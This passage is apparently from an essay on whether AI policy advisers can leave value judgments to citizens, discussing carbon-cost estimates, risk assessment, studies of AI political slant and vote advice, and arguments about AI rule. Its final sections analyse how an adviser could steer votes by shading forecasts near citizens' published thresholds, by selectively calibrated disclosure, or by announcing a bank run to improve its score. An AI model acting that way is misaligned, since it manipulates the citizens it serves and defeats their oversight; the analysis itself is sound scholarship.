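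Which damage is counted can matter as much as the discount rate. From 2017 to 2020, the EPA under President Trump tried to count only climate damage within the United States, and applied rates of 3 and 7 per cent, while keeping the earlier models. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the resulting estimates were about seven times lower than the previous ones at the same 3 per cent rate. Whether an American regulator should count damage from a flood in Bangladesh is a question about values.

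Every version leaves some damage out. The EPA acknowledged that its 2023 models omit most of the effects of changing rainfall, most extreme weather and the chance of passing a tipping point. It noted that this implicitly values those harms at zero, and concluded that its figures were probably too low. The omissions come mainly from a lack of data, so they need not reflect anyone's politics, but they still push the total down.

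### Leaving the number out

In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained a shared estimate of the cost of greenhouse gas emissions. That May, the White House budget office told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) that the government would no longer keep a uniform figure. It expected the occasions for putting a money value on emissions to be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). In 2008, a federal appeals court had sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the department had put no value on lower emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

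On 12 February 2026 the administration went further and revoked the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). That removed the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars. The president and the head of the EPA advertised $1.3 trillion in savings, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. In August, two economists at the research institute Resources for the Future estimated in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that repealing the car standards would cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell whether the analysts disagree about the price of cars and fuel or about which effects to count. In late October the administration also decided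 to rescind the limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA had prepared its 2023 estimates for that methane rule.

The EPA has made a similar change for ordinary air pollution. Hirji reported in January 2026 (*EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*) that the agency would stop giving a money value to the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting ozone and fine particles, while still counting the cost to industry. The EPA said that its past figures had conveyed false precision, and that it would still consider the health effects. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, replied that it could publish a range, as it had done before. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a legal commentary more sympathetic to the agency, points out that the Clean Air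 Act mostly does not make standards depend on comparing costs with monetised health benefits, so the change does not by itself decide how strict the standards will be. Goffman has the stronger argument about uncertainty, because industry's costs are uncertain too and the EPA still counts them in dollars. Each figure in the new analysis may be accurate, but a reader who compares the dollar totals will see only costs.

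### Risk assessment and risk management

American officials have been trying to separate the facts from the decision for decades. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a hazard does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. An assessment has four steps:

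1. Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a disease at all.
2. Dose-response assessment estimates how the chance of disease changes with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter.
4. Risk characterisation combines the other steps into an estimate of harm, with its uncertainties.

If a town finds a solvent in its wells, the assessors might conclude that it would cause two extra cancers over thirty years. The managers would then weigh that against the cost of a filter and the other demands on the town's budget.

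The committee found that risk assessment requires judgment at many points, where the evidence runs out and assessors have to choose an assumption, such as whether a very low dose does any harm. It called these choices risk assessment policy, and recommended that agencies write guidelines settling them in advance, so that nobody could pick assumptions to suit a particular case. In the Red Book, the committee recommended a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk, but it rejected a proposal to move assessments into a separate scientific body, partly because assessors and managers need to talk to each other.

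Critics continued to find value judgments in the risk assessors' work. Ashford's *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process* (1988) argued that the difficulty centres on how much evidence should trigger regulation, which is Rudner's problem of inductive risk. The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that officials and the people affected take part from the start, including in deciding which harms to study. Its *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that agencies first ask what they could do about a hazard, then design an assessment that compares those options. The report still sought to protect the scientific findings from political pressure.

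In the town with the solvent, this would mean asking residents before the study whether they care only about cancer, or also about miscarriages, house prices and the taste of the water. An AI adviser needs the same instructions. If it chooses the outcomes itself, citizens can weigh only what it measured. Residents could add an outcome later, but they might never learn that it was missing.

### Menus of scenarios

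When experts cannot avoid value assumptions, they can offer several results and state the assumptions behind each. In 2015 the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch compared this job to mapmaking. Experts would map alternative policies and their side effects, and citizens who disliked what a policy involved could reconsider its goal, as Weber's account also allows.

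The table of growth rates and values above is a small menu of this kind. An adviser can also turn a menu into a threshold. Suppose a rule would cut emissions in 2030 at a cost of $200 a tonne. By the EPA's figures, a tonne does $230 of harm at a discount rate of 2 per cent, so the rule is worth having, but only $140 at 2.5 per cent, so it is not. The break-even rate is about 2.2 per cent and, as with the minimum wage, citizens only need to decide whether the rate should be higher or lower than that.

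However, a menu with three discount rates, two scopes of damage, two treatments of tipping points and three population forecasts would have 36 results, and few citizens would read them all. A computer could calculate every one, but somebody would have to decide which few to show. The choice matters because people tend to favour the middle of three options. The EPA's presentation called $190 the "central" estimate. If the agency had offered rates of 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent, the middle figure for 2020 would have been $340.

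Value assumptions can also affect the design of the scenarios. Most of the scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C in the climate panel's 2014 report relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, mainly by burning plants for energy and burying the gas. The computer models behind such scenarios are designed to find the cheapest path, and a high discount rate reduces the weight given to later costs. In 2019 Johannes Emmerling and colleagues calculated that cutting the rate from 5 to 2 per cent would more than halve the amount by which emissions overshoot the target before removal makes up the difference. A politician choosing among the 2014 scenarios might have thought that physics and engineering made late removal necessary, when part of the reason was a judgment about how much later costs matter. Labels can alert politicians to such assumptions only if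 the people who write them have noticed the assumptions.

### Measuring political slant in AI

Millions of people already get political information from AI. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 AI models' answers to 30 political questions. People perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on most of the questions, and the perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed to the public, which may differ from how well they reflected the evidence. If one party is mistaken about a subject, an accurate report on it could look slanted to that party's supporters.

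AI companies have built their own tests. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a grading model judges whether both requests received equally good help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95 per cent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. More importantly, this kind of test can't detect a slant in the choice of subject. An adviser could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax and still leave flood damage out of every forecast.

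*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also from 2025, by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that no system can be fully neutral, because its developers have to choose training data, wording and which views count as reasonable, and they have no neutral position from which to choose. It concludes that developers should approximate neutrality. A system might decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or state its own slant openly, and society could also keep a variety of systems with different outlooks. This position is sensible, because some systems can be much closer to neutral than others even if none is fully neutral. Each method has drawbacks, though. For example, refusing to answer is neutral only if the system refuses both sides equally often.

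In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December the budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts, partly by requiring companies to supply documents about their models.

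The best part of the order is its exception for judgments that users can see, which is close to the remedy of labelled assumptions. But the order singles out one side's ideas as dogma, which makes it a poor guide to neutrality, and a later president could substitute a different example. It also does little about omissions. An AI that never mentioned climate damage when comparing car standards might pass as neutral, because no sentence would contain a partisan judgment.

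### Voting for people's long-term interests

An adviser that tries to serve people's interests has to decide how far ahead to look, which brings back the problem of discounting. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for an AI to represent a voter. A delegate votes as the voter would, and a trustee uses its own judgment about what is best for the voter. The British politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a 1774 speech to his constituents.

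The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on their behalf on 15 proposals, ten on contested matters such as immigration and abortion, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes or a no would be for the person, using scales from 0 to 100. In one version they gave a score for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores with a formula:

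U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The model votes for the option with the higher total. When α is 1, all the periods count equally, and when α is small, the near future dominates. Suppose a carbon limit scores 40, 45, 55, 65, 70 and 75 over the six periods, and having no limit scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. If α is 1, the totals are 350 and 285, and the model votes for the limit. If α is 0.5, the same forecasts give totals of about 91 and 109, and the model votes against it.

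When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, they agreed more with experts on the settled issues. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. On the contested issues, they moved towards each model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent, which was usually the liberal one. GPT-4o's votes matched its own default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was greatest for imaginary Republicans. Votes cast for them on contested issues matched the models' defaults 19 per cent of the time under delegates and 62 per cent under trustees. For imaginary Democrats, the match fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

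Every model's default position agreed with the experts on all five settled issues, so a model that simply drifted towards its own opinions would seem wise on settled questions and biased on contested ones. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the trustees reasoned their way to the expert view. The pattern also had exceptions. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly less as a trustee, partly because its answers on tariffs depended on the wording, and Claude Sonnet became less likely to vote in line with its default on the minimum wage. Since a model wrote the biographies, no real person could say whether a trustee's vote had served them. Newer models may behave differently, but Fulay and colleagues found a larger gap between delegate and trustee in the two bigger models than in the two smaller ones, which gives no reason to expect the gap to shrink by itself.

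### Vote advice in Japan and Germany

Some people now ask AI how to vote. During Japan's election campaign of early 2026, one voter suspected that a chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he started asking it to answer as a neutral third party (Asia News Network, *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election*). In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested what AI systems tell such voters. In the last week of the campaign, they sent 36,300 requests to five systems with web search. Each request described an imaginary voter by sex and region, and most also gave the voter's opinion on one issue, such as nuclear power. The system had to recommend one of eleven parties.

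The voter's opinions affected recommendations far more than anything else about the voter. When the voter opposed an amendment to Japan's pacifist constitution, the systems became 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the system. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing views on this and several other issues, but the systems seldom divided their recommendations among the three. Four more powerful models tested in March showed the same pattern. When the voter gave no opinion, three of the five systems most often recommended the ruling Liberal Democrats, so the systems were not simply left-wing.

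Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources available to the systems. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software from their websites, while the Communist Party runs an open site and publishes its own newspaper online, which looks much like an ordinary one. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several systems. Their explanation is plausible but not proven, because links show what a system cited, not what changed its recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1 per cent of its answers, so we can learn almost nothing from its citations about what it had read.

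The form of the question probably contributed too. Suppose a system rates three parties as almost equal matches for a voter, with the Communists barely ahead. If it has to name one party, it may recommend the Communists to every such voter despite the tiny difference. An adviser that listed all three parties and explained where they differ would avoid this.

Refusals were politically uneven too. GPT-5 Mini declined to choose for 21 per cent of voters with right-wing opinions and 16 per cent of those with left-wing ones. The figure was about 37 per cent for those who wanted tighter rules on foreign workers or permanent residents. A company that made its system refuse more often, hoping to avoid bias, might withhold answers mainly from one side.

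In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall argues that an adviser should take voters' stated values as given, check politicians' claims against their records, and say which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. He discloses that he is paid to advise Meta and other firms. His proposal goes further than a facts-only adviser because it ends in advice about candidates, but it relies on the same division between facts and values. He also expects parties to start writing their websites for AI systems to read, which would make any adviser that treats party material as evidence easy to manipulate.

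The lean can also go the other way. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party to each. They compared its answers with a standard formula:

match = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between voter and party)

The formula recommends the party with the highest score, and the highest possible score is zero. Gemini recommended the same party as the formula for just under 70 per cent of voters. For a slim majority of voters, Gemini's recommendation was a closer match than the party they had chosen, and the improvement was larger among people with little education or interest in politics. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW.

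The formula covers only taxes and spending, immigration, and climate. Atkinson and Saproza used those three issues because the survey asked voters both where they stood on them and how much they cared. A voter who chose her party because of the war in Ukraine would get advice that left out her reason. The choice of issues can also change which party the formula recommends. A voter might place herself at 8, 9 and 3 on the three scales, which run from 1 to 11, and give them importance 2, 5 and 4. If Party A stands at 5, 10 and 9, and Party B at 8, 4 and 3, Party A scores −(6 + 5 + 24) = −35 and Party B scores −(0 + 25 + 0) = −25, so the formula recommends B. Without the climate question, the scores are −11 and −25, and it recommends A.

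## Reasons for leaving the values to citizens

A German voter whose voting advice leaves out the war in Ukraine can fairly complain that she should have chosen the issues. People give different reasons for leaving such choices to citizens. Some hold that value judgments are neither true nor false, so nobody can be an expert on them (the no-truth reason). Others accept that moral truths may exist but say ordinary people cannot tell who knows them (the no-test reason). Still others say citizens are entitled to decide even if an AI would decide better (the entitlement reason). While AI was bad at moral argument, it hardly mattered which reason was right, because all three supported leaving the values to citizens.

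The three reasons are different objections to the argument for epistocracy, which is that those who know the right answers should rule. According to the no-truth reason, there are no right answers to know. According to the entitlement reason, knowing them would not justify power. The no-test reason is that even if right answers exist and knowing them would justify power, we have no test for who knows them. As Estlund asks in *Making truth safe for democracy*, "Who will know the knowers?"

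### Votes as preferences

Economists and political scientists usually treat a vote as an expression of preference, like an order in a restaurant. Estlund finds this odd, because a vote at the end of a public debate looks more like an opinion about what is best for the community. He suspects that they treat votes this way partly for political reasons. Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of group choice, rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because it could justify government by an elite. That concern is a reason to hope that there are no moral truths, but it is not evidence for that view.

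Estlund mainly objects that the no-truth reason makes the case against rule by the wise depend on a theory that philosophers will probably always dispute. The reason also proves less than its supporters want, because if no value judgment is true, then "citizens should choose the government's aims" is not true either, and a dictator who prefers his own aims has made no mistake.

The view that a vote only records a preference does not keep AI away from the values, because a citizen's preference is a fact that an AI might predict. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a short list of statements to represent the participants. Of the participants, 84 per cent said that their statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. A better system could fill in everybody's ballot. Someone who thinks that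 votes are only preferences could object to the system's errors, but not to the idea of using it.

Moral relativism is a weak reason for leaving values to citizens, for a similar reason. Van der Haak, in *The Incompatibility of Moral Relativism and Brennan's Argument for Epistocracy*, considers the view that moral facts depend on a society's own morality. If that is right, no expert can know better than the society as a whole. But what a society's morality is, and what it implies for a new case, would then be questions for social science, and an AI that had read every survey and court judgment might answer them very well.

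### Moral realism and AI moral competence

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is right, people can be mistaken about value weights, just as they can about forecasts. Ruth counted one person leaving poverty as equal to 0.8 lost jobs, and Jean counted it as equal to 4. A realist can say that a weight of zero is wrong and that one of the two women may be much closer to the truth than the other, without believing that there is one exact true weight. An AI might then judge the weights better than either of them.

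Moral realism does not show that an AI would know the moral facts, however. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that talk of artificial moral experts assumes that moral expertise is possible, which is disputed. Language models also learn from what people have written, including their mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare a system that predicts moral opinions to one that predicts how people answer maths questions. Even perfect predictions of those answers would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and would not show that the system understood arithmetic.

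*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for AI's moral competence. It reexamines MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make. Leading models' written answers had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of those points. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the checklists themselves, and the best three models' lists included 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. On a hundred dilemmas, the models also listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had listed.

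This is good evidence that the models can find the considerations that matter, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. Meta's small LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although LLaMA's written analyses scored far lower. Listing considerations therefore seems easier than weighing them. A long list is also more likely than a short one to include any given point. Most political disputes continue after both sides have agreed on the list, as with Ruth and Jean, who both know that jobs and poverty matter.

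Kilov and colleagues also tested weighing. They asked six AI models and some members of the public to say which features of a dilemma mattered, how much and why, and other members of the public compared the answers in pairs. On twelve dilemmas from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the laypeople. GPT-4o's advantage in spotting the relevant features was equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then wrote twelve new dilemmas that included irrelevant details, as in real life. On these, three of the six models did worse than laypeople at spotting what mattered, and the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have won about 41 per cent of comparisons. Newer models may do better, but the drop suggests that familiar, tidy dilemmas had made the older ones look more capable than they were.

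The experiment also included moral philosophers, and the judges did not rate them above laypeople on any measure. The ratings don't show whether philosophers are no better at everyday dilemmas or whether they are better but lay judges can't tell, as the no-test reason predicts.

### Ratings of AI moral advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. They used twenty columns published after the model's release and gave the model one of his replies as a style example. The judges were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, none of whom knew who had written what. They rated the two sources about equally useful, but picked the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time when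 they had to choose. The academics and clergy picked it slightly more often than not, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

In a second experiment, 642 people saw the same dilemmas. When they had to choose an adviser before reading any advice, 27 per cent of choices favoured AI. The share was 47 per cent when they read both pieces of advice with the authors named, and 54 per cent when the researchers hid the names.

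These results show that many people would find an AI's moral advice worth having, but not that the advice is right. The question was which advice was more useful, and advice can help someone think clearly while leading them to the wrong conclusion. The names attached to the advice changed people's choices even though the advice stayed the same, so the choices partly reflected who people thought had written it. Similarly, *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

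Good writing can raise a rating too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), people rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions above those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their judges rated the content and the prose together.

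Finding better judges would not solve the problem of checking advice about values. People can treat a panel's approval as proof that advice is right only if they already know that the panel judges well, and that is the kind of knowledge they lack. A distinguished rabbi and a distinguished atheist philosopher may approve of opposite advice on assisted dying. Forecasts avoid this problem because they are scored against outcomes, so a forecaster's Brier score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes its prose.

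A high rating does not even show that advice has changed what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to an AI or a person about how much to give to charity. They preferred the AI, but they donated no more or less than people who got no advice. By contrast, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five changed people's judgments even when it gave no argument.

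### What a convincing test would change

Some tests of moral advice exist, but they mostly serve to rule out bad advisers. An adviser that contradicts itself on the same question must be wrong at least once, and *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reported in 2023 that an early ChatGPT did this. A more ambitious test would be to train an AI only on texts written before 1750 and see whether it condemned slavery. If it did, people today would be impressed because they already know that slavery is wrong. Citizens would most like an expert on questions where they disagree, such as assisted dying or immigration, but on those questions they have no agreed answer to compare with the AI's.

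Suppose, however, that by 2040 an AI has passed a test of judgment about values that convinces everyone, and the government proposes to let it decide how much a lost job counts against a person leaving poverty. People who wanted citizens to decide only because no such test existed should now agree. Their reason supports leaving values to citizens only until an AI or a person can prove good judgment about them.

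The answer is different under the entitlement reason, because that reason doesn't depend on citizens being the best judges. Citizens might still vote to let the AI set the weight, as legislatures let central banks set interest rates, but they would have to be free to take the power back. If votes are only preferences, the test can't have shown that the AI knows the right weight, though the government could still use the AI to predict each citizen's own weight.

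It also matters whom the test has to convince. Estlund requires a justification that no qualified point of view rejects, so a reasonable minority could block the AI even if most people trusted it. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he grants that education makes people better at ruling, but he thinks a reasonable person can doubt that educated people would rule better than everyone together, since the educated may share biases of class or race that cancel the benefit. Likewise, a citizen could accept that an AI has read more moral philosophy than anyone alive and still suspect that its training gave it a bias that no test has looked for. By this standard, the no-test reason might last almost as long as the entitlement reason.

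### The right to decide and its critics

Estlund's question "What makes you boss?" and Christiano's argument for equal citizenship both support the entitlement reason. Lazar and Manuali add that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves. They conclude that language models shouldn't automate those parts or replace fair procedures for settling conflicts of interests and values. They think the models could still help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

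Jason Brennan's argument against letting incompetent people vote is a serious challenge to leaving the values to citizens. According to Bet On It, it rests on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that moral unreasonableness, like political ignorance or incompetence, justifies denying citizens authority over others. A vote is a small share of power over other people, so the right to run one's own life can't explain the right to vote. Even a citizen in a perfect democracy can be outvoted, and Estlund doubts that democratic arrangements as such can spare people from being ruled against their will.

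Brennan's tenet has awkward results when the alternative to citizens' judgment is an AI's. If competence means doing as well as the best available judge, a superior AI would make every citizen incompetent. If it means meeting a fixed standard, a good AI adviser could reduce ignorance by telling more voters what a policy would do, but it would not make morally unreasonable voters reasonable. A voter who is pleased by a perfect forecast of harm to a minority is still unreasonable, and nobody has yet found a neutral way to identify such voters.

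Equality may be a better basis for the entitlement than self-rule. Ruth and Jean have one vote each, so neither outranks the other, even though one of them will lose. That explains what was wrong with Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. But it doesn't obviously count against an AI government, under which Ruth and Jean would also be equal, since neither would have any say.

### Donahue on rule by AI

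Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. This is plausible for some of the objections. An AI belongs to no social class, so it would not favour its own. No group of citizens would be insulted by having fewer votes than another. Worries about rulers who enrich themselves would apply to the company that runs the AI, but a strict enough law might control that company.

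One objection that might survive is Aristotle's point, reported by Estlund, that the wisest person in a city may still decide better with others than alone. To answer it, the AI would have to outperform every group, including groups it belongs to. An AI advised by nurses and prisoners, for example, might decide better than the same AI without them. But as Estlund notes, the nurses and prisoners could contribute without having votes, and Aristotle conceded that someone might be so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would be pointless.

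Donahue's own objection is that epistocracy, in any form, does not give a people enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a collective, since individuals could still be brave or generous under any government. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions. If a wise machine had ordered abolition in 1733, the result would have been far better, but it would not have been the British people's achievement.

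The example also shows how much harm the objection has to justify. A person enslaved in 1733 would have had no patience with the idea that Britain needed a century to achieve abolition for itself. The value of the achievement must be weighed against the harm people do before they get it right, and a people that ends a wrong has usually been responsible for it. The objection is more persuasive where the AI's decisions would be only a little better, or where a mistake harms only the people who make it.

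Donahue's objection also supports a different arrangement from the right to an equal say. A people could build a moral record by deciding a few major questions, such as whether to accept refugees or abolish the death penalty, and let an AI settle the rest. Someone who thinks citizens have a right to decide would want them to control the parking rules too, or at least to choose who does. Neither view rules out an adviser that forecasts how many refugees would come. Donahue's objection would still apply if AI improved, because he grants from the start that the AI would decide better.

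### When the means matter in themselves

These reasons all concern who should choose the aims, but people also object to some ways of achieving them. Suppose a country wants 50,000 more soldiers. Recruiting volunteers would cost £3 billion a year more than conscription and have the same effect on security. If citizens have told their adviser that they care about security and public money, conscription serves those aims better. A citizen who shares those aims but thinks it wrong to force people into the army would still object.

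The natural reply is that the adviser can list the means among the things to be weighed, counting "a year of forced service" as one of the results of conscription. Volunteers would cost an extra £3 billion, or £60,000 for each of the 50,000 people who would avoid a year's conscription, and citizens can decide whether that is worth paying. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a full description of an outcome includes the process that led to it, which allows for this. The reply works fairly well here, since many people would accept conscription in an emergency but not to save a few pounds.

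A list of good and bad results leaves out part of what some people believe about torture. Suppose kidnappers are about to torture five hostages, and torturing a captured accomplice would give the police a 40 per cent chance of freeing the hostages first. On average, four people would be tortured if the police did this (the accomplice, plus 0.6 × 5 hostages) and five if they did not. Someone who only counts torture as a very bad result should therefore recommend torturing the accomplice. But people who think the state must never torture anyone do not want it to minimise the number of people tortured. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's terms, the ban on torture is a constraint on what the state may do, not a goal for it to promote.

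Giving more weight to torture by the police fixes the formula in some cases but not others. If it counts ten times as much as torture by kidnappers, the totals are 13 and 5, and the police should refrain. But suppose rogue officers will torture three suspects next week unless the police torture one officer today to learn their names. The weighted totals are then 10 if they do and 30 if they don't, so torture again comes out better. An infinite weight fails too, because every police force has some chance of torturing someone, and reducing that chance even slightly would outweigh preventing crime and everything else.

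A better arrangement is for citizens to ban certain means before weighing the options, and have the adviser forecast only the options that remain. Citizens then have to decide what counts as torture, which is a thick concept, and whether it includes a month of solitary confinement. They also need to know how each option would work. If the adviser forecasts only that burglaries would fall by a fifth, they won't know that the police would achieve this by searching every teenager in the area. Because citizens can't ban a method they haven't thought of, a facts-only adviser should describe the means in detail even when nobody has asked.

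### Dewey on ends and means

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people do not fully know what they value until they learn what they must do or give up to get it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic story in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then keep burning down houses to get more. Roast pork is good, but nobody can sensibly judge how good it is as an aim while ignoring the houses. Dewey called an aim an "end-in-view", a provisional plan that a person revises as the means and consequences become clear.

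If he was right, citizens would have to revise their values as forecasts come in, as Christiano also expects. A county's residents may want faster trains until they learn that the new line would run through an old neighbourhood, and only then discover how much they care about the neighbourhood. Even then, people who read that 400 houses would disappear may not know what it is like to lose them.

In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre in a seven-month trial. Polls beforehand showed most residents against the charge, but after the trial ended a majority of the city's voters voted to bring it back. Traffic had fallen by about a fifth, more than many people had expected. The opponents may have predicted too little benefit, in which case a trusted forecast could have changed their minds without a trial. But they may instead have discovered that they valued quiet streets more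 than they had thought. They could not have learned that from a traffic forecast, so a city in that position would do better to run the trial before asking people how much weight they give to each outcome.

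## Whether a facts-only adviser stays within its role

Even if a government adopts the proposed division, the AI or whoever runs it could gradually end up making value judgments without anyone changing the rules.

### Deciding through the forecast

Suppose a citizen, Nadia, gives one lost job the same weight as one person lifted out of poverty. The 2021 forecast for a $15 minimum wage was that 1.4 million jobs would be lost and 0.9 million people would leave poverty, so she opposes the rise. If the forecaster had put the job losses at 0.8 million, she would have supported it. The forecaster therefore determines her vote, even though she chose her own values and applied them correctly. She can't tell afterwards whether the forecast was wrong, because nobody can observe how many jobs the law alone destroyed.

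An adviser can steer the decision more easily when citizens state their values precisely. Ruth, Omar and Jean had weights of 0.8, 1.2 and 4. If 0.9 million people would leave poverty, Omar supports the rise when job losses are below 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 million, and his vote decides the matter. An adviser whose owners want the rise can work out this threshold from the published weights and get below it by cutting the estimate of 1.4 million by less than a quarter. If the adviser has to stay within the range economists would find credible, say 0.8 to 2 million, it can change Omar's vote but not the other two, because Ruth would change sides only below 0.72 million and Jean only above 3.6 million. A legislature could require the forecast before citizens state their weights, but an AI that had read enough surveys could guess the weights.

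An adviser can also steer people while giving only calibrated forecasts. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what evidence a judge will see. To apply their numbers to policy, suppose a legislature will vote on 100 laws, of which 30 would eliminate few jobs and 70 would eliminate many. The adviser knows which are which. Citizens support a law if the chance that it eliminates few jobs is at least 50 per cent, so an adviser that told them everything would win support for 30 laws. If it instead gives a chance of 50 per cent for those 30 and for 30 of the others, and zero for the remaining 40, citizens support 60 laws.

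The adviser passes a calibration test, because exactly half the laws it gave a 50 per cent chance of eliminating few jobs do eliminate few. Its Brier score is 0.15 and could have been zero, but a citizen would object only if she knew that a better score was possible. The best way to find out is to compare the adviser with another forecaster who knows as much.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

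In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction of failure from an AI with an excellent public record of forecasting would frighten depositors more than a rumour would.

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30 per cent, few depositors react, and the true chance of failure is 10 per cent. If it is 30 per cent or higher, most of them withdraw their money, and the true chance is 98 per cent. Only 10 per cent and 98 per cent would therefore be accurate forecasts. An AI instructed only to report the truth has no basis for choosing between them. The reason for choosing 10 per cent is that bank failures are bad, which is a value judgment.

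Scoring makes this worse. A forecaster who reports the true probability p expects a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.02 for the alarming one. Lower scores are better, so an AI trained only on its score would have a reason to announce the run. Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes.

Almost everyone prefers the bank to survive, but other cases divide people. A German party normally needs 5 per cent of the vote to receive its share of seats in parliament. Suppose a party has 6 per cent support, but half its supporters will switch if they expect it to fall short. A forecast of either 3 or 6 per cent would then come true, so whoever chooses which to publish decides whether the party enters parliament, and perhaps who governs. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani,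 proved that if people's reactions to a public forecast change gradually, an accurate forecast exists. They did not prove that there is only one.

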